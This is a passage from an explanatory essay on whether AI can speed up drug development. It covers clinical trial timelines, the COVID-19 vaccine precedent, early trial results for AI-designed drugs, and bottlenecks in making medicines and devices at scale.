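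Surrogates also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 analysis of cancer research, which found that the FDA had accepted surrogate endpoints for about 92% of blood cancer approvals but only about half of solid tumour approvals. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. The analysis estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner would raise this spending by 7% to 23%. If AI makes good drugs plentiful and trials stay slow, companies may therefore concentrate on the diseases with the quickest trials.

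### How COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year

BioNTech and Pfizer first gave their COVID-19 vaccine to volunteers in April 2020, and the FDA authorised it less than eight months later, on 11 December. Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines as evidence that trials can go very fast when a treatment or vaccine works well.

Much of the usual delay was avoidable. Pfizer and BioNTech combined Phases 2 and 3 instead of finishing one phase before planning the next, and started the combined trial in July, about three months after the first injections. Regulators reviewed data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. The companies opened well over 100 trial sites and recruited more than 43,000 people in less than four months. None of this required a new scientific method, so other drug programmes could do much of it if someone paid for the extra staff and accepted the risk of wasted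 work.

Other unusual conditions also helped the trial finish quickly. The virus was spreading so widely that 170 participants had caught COVID-19 by the final analysis, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have taken more than a year to collect as many cases. Oxford researchers testing a different vaccine extended their trials to Brazil partly because infections in Britain were falling. COVID-19 also appears within days of infection, so researchers did not have to wait long to see who fell ill. Volunteers were plentiful, and governments had agreed to buy hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

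Scientists also had a head start from years of research on related coronaviruses, which had shown them which viral protein to use and how to hold it in the right shape. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, so instant design would have saved almost no time. Nearly all the time between design and authorisation was spent on testing and preparation.

Even in this case, checking for harm took longer than proving that the vaccine worked. Pfizer announced on 9 November that early results showed more than 90% protection. The FDA wanted two months of follow-up after the last dose for at least half the participants, so the company didn't apply for authorisation until 20 November. The trial was also too small to detect myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. American health officials found it later by monitoring millions of people after the rollout.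 It occurred in about 1 in 25,000 males aged 12 to 29 after a second dose of this type of vaccine.

The vaccines suggest that a one-year programme is plausible for a very effective product against a common disease that develops quickly. They are poor evidence that drugs for dementia or ageing could be tested as quickly, because even a perfectly organised trial of those drugs would have to last for years.

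### The record of AI-designed drugs

The first AI-designed drugs have now been in trials long enough to give some evidence. The best-known is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

Its Phase 2a trial in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The main aim was to check safety, but doctors also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. IntuitionLabs, citing the *Nature Medicine* paper, reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

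The difference is encouraging because the disease normally gets worse. But with so few patients, the plausible range for the drug (a gain of 11 to 186 millilitres) overlaps with the range for the placebo (a loss of 116 to a gain of 76). The gap between the averages is roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. By the formula above, a trial would need about 36 patients per group to detect an effect that large, twice as many as this one had. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

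Insilico announced the first doses of its drug in June 2023 and the first results in November 2024, about 17 months later. Each patient took the drug for only three of those months. Most of the time was spent finding patients with an uncommon disease and analysing the data, both of which better organisation could have shortened.

IntuitionLabs cites an analysis in which only eight AI-designed drugs, or 6.8% of those counted, had completed Phase 2. The Business Times' *AI for life science* reports that roughly 175 AI-originated programmes have entered human trials and that the FDA has approved none of them. It projected that 15 to 20 would enter pivotal trials, the large ones that support approval, in 2026. Most of these programmes are too recent to have finished, so the lack of approvals is weak evidence about whether the drugs work.

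Success rates by phase are more useful, though the samples are small. In 2024, analysts at Boston Consulting Group and their colleagues counted how many AI-discovered molecules had completed each phase.

| Phase | AI-discovered molecules that succeeded | Plausible range | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68% to 97% | About 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% | 29% to 40% |

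The Phase 1 result looks like a real improvement, unless companies chose unusually safe targets. Chemists can influence a drug's safety and how long it stays in the body through its design. The Phase 2 result covers only ten drugs, so the true success rate could be much worse than usual or much better. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) interprets the figures as a sign that AI makes better molecules but hasn't yet been shown to choose better targets, which fits the data.

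*Must AI cure cancer?* cites a more optimistic Goldman Sachs analysis of about 100 AI-developed candidates, which puts their overall success rate at about 10%, compared with 6% historically. Because so few of these drugs have completed Phase 3, the figure presumably relies on assumptions about the later stages.

Phase 2 matters most because it is the first serious test of whether acting on a drug's target helps patients. In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), David Shaywitz describes a model that he and his co-authors published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. They compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each step of drug development, and found that raising clinical success, especially around Phase 2, would help most. They called the evidence of AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". Much of the work on AI focuses on finding molecules, where data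 are plentiful and feedback is quick.

Whether any AI drug has succeeded in Phase 3 depends on what counts as an AI drug. Takeda, a Japanese drugmaker, reported in December 2025 that its psoriasis pill zasocitinib had beaten a placebo in two Phase 3 trials. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* reports that the pill is awaiting an FDA decision. Its designers used software from the company Schrödinger that combines physics simulations with machine learning, a method they didn't call AI at the time. The pill's target was already well known, so its success is good evidence that computers can help design a molecule, but not that they can discover what causes a disease.

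Moderna and Merck have also announced a successful Phase 3 trial of a personalised melanoma treatment. An algorithm chooses mutations from each patient's tumour, and the companies make an mRNA vaccine that targets them. Patients receive the vaccine with Merck's existing drug Keytruda, and the combination delayed the return of the cancer. The trial began in 2023, so the result took about three years even though software designed the treatment.

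Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, expects moderate gains. He told the Financial Times that within a decade AI could cut average development time from 12 years to about eight, and that he hoped it would raise the approval rate for drugs entering trials from 8% to 12%, according to Hindustan Times. If companies started the same number of trials, they would get 50% more new medicines, about four years sooner on average. He knows the industry far better than most forecasters, but he is presumably thinking of AI much like today's, whereas Amodei is describing far more capable AI.

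### More candidates for the same patients

If AI makes drug candidates cheap, companies may start more trials than hospitals can run. The number of candidates has roughly doubled while US approvals have stayed at around 50 a year, according to *Uneven Frontiers*, an essay from a16z, an investment firm that backs biotechnology companies. Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor at Atlas Venture, warned in October 2026 that AI would reduce the industry's productivity for three to five years before it improved.

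Booth argues that AI models work best on familiar biology, so companies use them to make more drugs against targets that are already popular. In Pearlman's summary, Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets, and more than 30 against each of at least 30 targets. He expects these programmes to compete for safety testing, manufacturing capacity and trial patients. He accepts that patients may still benefit, because the best drug could come from a crowded field, but investors would pay for many failures.

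Crowding can also make each trial larger. Once a disease has a good treatment, doctors can't ethically give patients a placebo in many trials, so a new drug has to be tested against the existing one. If a drug beats a placebo by 0.4 standard deviations but beats the current treatment by only 0.1, the number of patients needed per group rises from 98 to 1,568. A hundred companies testing slightly different versions of one drug would therefore use up patients far faster than a few companies testing much better drugs.

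Pearlman adds that the number of patients and trial sites doesn't grow with funding. That is true for rare diseases, where a trial may need a large share of everyone who has the condition, but trials for common diseases have more patients left to recruit. About 7% of American cancer patients join a treatment trial. The rest often can't, because their hospital has none to offer or the rules exclude them. More trial staff, simpler rules and visits closer to home could raise that share considerably, and money would help with all three.

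Regulators can also reduce the number of patients each drug needs. In February 2026, the FDA's leaders announced that they would normally ask for one convincing large trial, with supporting evidence, instead of two. This would mainly free patients for other drugs, because companies often run the two trials at the same time. To start early trials sooner, Teslo recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most studies and the company only notifies the regulator. People in the industry told her that this gets the drug to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

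## Making medicines and medical equipment in quantity

A factory problem can keep a drug from patients for a year or more after a trial has shown that it works. Apitegromab, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, succeeded in a Phase 3 trial in October 2024, but the FDA refused to approve it in September 2025. The drug's developer, Scholar Rock, said in *FDA Issues Complete Response Letter (CRL) for Apitegromab* (2025) that the sole reason was what inspectors had found at a contractor's vial-filling plant in Indiana. The company reapplied in March 2026, listing a second filling plant as well as the Indiana one, according to Fierce Pharma's *Scholar Rock ditches Novo’s legacy Catalent plant in FDA refiling*. In August it dropped the Indiana plant, and the patient organisation Cure SMA (2026) said the review would continue with the other one. The FDA's new deadline was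 30 September 2026, a year after the refusal.

Drugmakers have to move from the small batches used in a trial to the quantities that patients need, a step called scale-up. They also have to validate each production line by showing, with repeated full-size batches, that it makes the same product every time. How hard this is depends mostly on the kind of product.

### Pills, proteins and treatments for one patient

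The demand in this table is invented, and the building times are rough.

| Product | People treated in a year | Equipment | Time to build and validate a new plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill, 50 mg a day | 10 million | 2 tablet presses, plus a chemical plant | 3 to 4 years for the chemical plant |
| Antibody, 750 mg every two weeks | 10 million | 186 large bioreactors | 4 to 5 years |
| A patient's own altered cells, given once | 100,000 | 2,740 workstations | About 3 years |

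The active ingredient in most pills is a small molecule, which chemists make through a series of reactions. One machine can press 300,000 tablets an hour, so output depends more on the supply of the active ingredient. Ten million people would need about 180 tonnes of it a year, and some of the starting materials may come from only one or two suppliers. Companies can often adapt an existing chemical plant in a year or two.

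Biological drugs, such as antibodies, are large proteins made by living cells. Staff grow the cells in steadily larger vessels for about a month, then run the main tank, or bioreactor, for about two weeks and purify the protein. A bioreactor's yearly output is:

output = V × c × r × n

V is the tank's volume, c is the amount of protein per litre, r is the share of protein left after purification, and n is the number of runs a year. A 15,000-litre tank with 5 grams per litre, 70% recovery and 20 runs makes about 1,050 kilograms a year. The dose in the table is roughly the starting dose of lecanemab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, for a 75-kilogram adult. Ten million patients on that dose would need 195 tonnes a year. Cells also respond to small changes in temperature or nutrients, so a process that works in one plant may give a different product in another.

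In CAR-T therapy for blood cancers, staff take a patient's immune cells, alter them to attack the cancer, multiply them and put them back. Each batch treats one person and needs its own tests, so a bigger tank doesn't increase the number of patients treated. If a batch occupies a workstation for ten days, treating 100,000 people a year takes 2,740 workstations and the trained staff to run them. The drugmaker Kite announced a CAR-T plant in Maryland in 2019, and the FDA approved it in 2022.

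For injected medicines, machines must also fill vials, syringes or pens in extremely clean rooms. Heat would destroy most proteins, so the maker can't use it to sterilise the finished product.

Part of validation takes a fixed time. To show that a medicine keeps for two years, a company has to store some for two years. Regulators usually accept a shorter shelf life at first and extend it as results arrive, so the test needn't delay the launch.

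### The mRNA vaccines of 2020 and 2021

The COVID-19 vaccine trials finished so quickly that manufacturing became the main limit. Pfizer and BioNTech had about 50 million doses for 2020 and Moderna had 20 million, according to *Synthetic Messenger RNA-Based Vaccines*. In 2021, Pfizer and BioNTech made about 3 billion, roughly 60 times as many, and Moderna shipped 807 million (King, 2024, *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*).

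A billion doses of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, at 30 micrograms each, contain only 30 kilograms of mRNA. But Pfizer also needed about 280 components from 86 suppliers in 19 countries. Lipids, the fatty molecules that enclose the mRNA, were among the scarcest.

*How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic* (Bown and Bollyky, 2021) traces the production of Pfizer's vaccine. Pfizer made the DNA template in Missouri. Plants in Massachusetts and in Mainz, Germany, used it to make mRNA, and plants in Michigan and Belgium mixed the mRNA with lipids and filled the vials. Lipids for the Belgian plant came from Britain. The European Union considered blocking exports of AstraZeneca's vaccine in early 2021, but its dependence on British lipids reportedly helped dissuade it.

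Vaccine makers also ran short of filters, pumps, skilled workers and the disposable bags that line bioreactors. CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine supply chains evolved over time* reports that Pfizer recycled filters and began making some lipids itself, and that the number of companies producing lipids for its vaccine rose from two to eight. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, told employees that the bottleneck was specialised raw materials, not factories, according to Opportimes' *Pfizer requires 280 components to produce Covid-19 vaccine*. He had an interest in making that claim because he was arguing against a proposal to waive vaccine patents, but other vaccine makers reported similar shortages.

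The US government gave COVID-19 vaccine makers priority for supplies, which delayed other medicines. The Indiana plant that later held up apitegromab had to give up its slot for filling a thyroid eye disease drug to bottle the vaccines.

Production grew so fast mainly because companies converted existing plants. BioNTech bought a factory in Marburg, Germany, from Novartis and had it running by February 2021, about five months after announcing the purchase. When it announced a new factory in Singapore in May 2021, it didn't expect to open it until 2023. Moderna had no large factory, so in May 2020 it signed a contract with the Swiss manufacturer Lonza. By January 2021, the first of three new lines in Switzerland was days from starting. Each line cost 70 million Swiss francs and could make about 100 million doses a year. Lonza then couldn't find enough skilled staff, and some deliveries were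 late.

Pfizer also avoided the difficult task of scaling up its mixers. The lipid particles form when two streams of liquid collide in a small mixer, and a larger mixer might have produced different particles, so engineers ran up to eight small mixers side by side. With practice, Pfizer cut the time to produce a batch from 110 days to 60, according to its *Expanding COVID-19 Manufacturing Efforts to Increase Global Vaccine Access*.

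In June 2021, Novavax announced that its protein vaccine, which it grows in insect cells, was 90% effective, but the FDA didn't authorise it until July 2022. King attributes most of the delay to manufacturing and quality problems, including purity that varied between factories. Contamination at a plant in Maryland also ruined 75 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Yet AstraZeneca, which also grows its vaccine in cells, made nearly 3 billion doses by the end of 2021, so production in cells can expand quickly too. By then, regulators had authorised 32 vaccines, and King thinks 27 of them had little effect on the course of the pandemic. He credits the success of the other five to their makers' ability to scale up.

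### The shortage of weight-loss drugs

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar. Novo Nordisk sells one of them, semaglutide, as Ozempic for diabetes and as Wegovy for weight loss. The FDA approved Wegovy in June 2021. By December, a contractor that filled Wegovy syringes had stopped work because of quality problems (Buntz, 2021, *Novo Nordisk faces Wegovy supply challenges in US*). The Business of Fashion identifies the contractor as Catalent and reports that Novo had also underestimated demand.

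Novo fixed that first problem by the end of 2022, but demand soon exceeded supply again and the company restricted starter doses. ABC News' *Novo Nordisk announces $6B investment in Ozempic, Wegovy amid shortages* reports that in 2024 the company had enough to start 25,000 Americans a week on Wegovy, four times as many as in late 2023. At that rate, 1.3 million Americans could start the drug each year, while roughly 100 million American adults have obesity.

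Filling the injection pens seems to have been the step that most limited supply. The FDA's *Declaratory Order* (2025) notes that semaglutide tablets weren't in shortage, although someone on the 14 mg daily tablet takes about 40 times as much semaglutide a week as someone on the highest Wegovy dose. This suggests that the pens were harder to supply, but it doesn't prove that the ingredient was plentiful, because far fewer people took the tablets.

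The companies spent heavily, though much of the new capacity was due too late to end the shortage.

| Investment | When announced | When extra output was due |
|---|---|---|
| Novo: about $9.5 billion for sites in Denmark and France | Late 2023 | Between the end of 2025 and 2029 |
| Novo: $11 billion for three Catalent filling plants | February 2024 | From 2026 |
| Eli Lilly: $9 billion for a site in Indiana | 2022 to 2024 | From the end of 2026 |

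The amounts for Novo come from Novo Nordisk, which also expected to spend more than $6 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024. The 2026 date for the Catalent plants comes from European Pharmaceutical Review. One of those plants is the Indiana plant that delayed apitegromab.

In December 2024, the FDA confirmed that the shortage of tirzepatide, Lilly's competing drug, was over, according to McDermott's *Semaglutide Shortage Resolved*. The agency declared the semaglutide shortage over on 21 February 2025, almost three years after it put Wegovy on its shortage list. Supply must have recovered mostly through contractors and through production lines that the companies had started earlier. The FDA relied largely on Novo's own figures and accepted that some patients still had trouble filling prescriptions. Pharmacies also met some of the demand by making copies of the drug.

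### Breathing machines without chips

Medical equipment depends on the same chip factories as computers and cars. In June 2021, the Dutch company Philips recalled millions of breathing machines, most of them for people with sleep apnoea, because foam inside them could break down. Its main rival, ResMed, could have sold far more machines, but it couldn't get enough electronic components. ResMed first expected the recall to add $300–350 million to its sales in the year to June 2022, but later cut that forecast to $200–250 million.

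Medical devices account for only about 1% of the world's demand for chips, so their makers had little influence with suppliers. ResMed partly got around the shortage in 2022 by selling a version of an older machine that stored its data on a memory card and didn't need the scarce part that connects to mobile networks. This redesign took months, whereas building a new chip factory takes years. AI could probably speed up such redesigns, but companies would still have to test the new versions, and regulators would have to clear some of them.

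### What AI could change

Better chemistry can raise output without a new plant. If a synthesis has 12 steps and each converts 85% of the material, only 14% reaches the end. At 95% a step, 54% does, so the same starting materials yield almost four times as much product. Real gains are usually smaller. In 2010, scientists at Merck and the enzyme company Codexis reported that an engineered enzyme for making the diabetes drug sitagliptin raised overall yield by 10% to 13% and equipment output by 53%.

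AI has since produced measured gains of this kind in laboratories, including the improved enzymes at the University of Illinois and GPT-5's cheaper test protein, but these results don't show that a full-size plant would gain as much. Pfizer says the Golden Batch platform it uses in its plants combines past production data, live data and staff expertise, but the company's description of its own tool doesn't establish how much more medicine the plants make as a result.

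AI also has to improve the step that limits supply. If it doubled the protein per litre in the antibody example, the number of bioreactors needed would fall from 186 to 93, which could save years of building. The same improvement in semaglutide production would have done little for Wegovy patients while injection pens were in short supply.

AI could also help with planning. Novo misjudged demand, and a good forecast would have helped a lot, but only if the company had trusted it enough to order filling lines years ahead.

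The largest savings may come from choosing products that are easy to make. Moderna's original COVID-19 vaccine used 100 micrograms of mRNA per dose, more than three times as much as Pfizer's. Wegovy patients in the United States use a new pen every week, while some other countries have a four-dose pen, which cuts the number of pens per patient by three-quarters. AI might find options like these early, while changing the product is still cheap. In 2023, researchers at Baidu and their colleagues reported in *Nature* that an algorithm had designed more stable mRNA for a COVID-19 vaccine. In mice, the new design produced up to 128 times as many antibodies as a standard design. If even a small part of that improvement carried over to people, each dose could contain much less mRNA, though lipids and vials might still run short.

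Orforglipron, Lilly's GLP-1 pill, is easier to make in quantity because it is a small molecule. Factories can synthesize it by ordinary chemistry and press it into tablets, with no pens to fill. Chemists at the Japanese company Chugai discovered it before 2018, without recent AI. Lilly also started production before the first Phase 3 results, and at the beginning of 2025 it held about $550 million of inventory for future launches, most of it orforglipron. Lilly would have had to write off much of that if the trials had failed. If AI made success in trials more likely, more companies could take that risk, and patients would wait much less for the drug after a good result.
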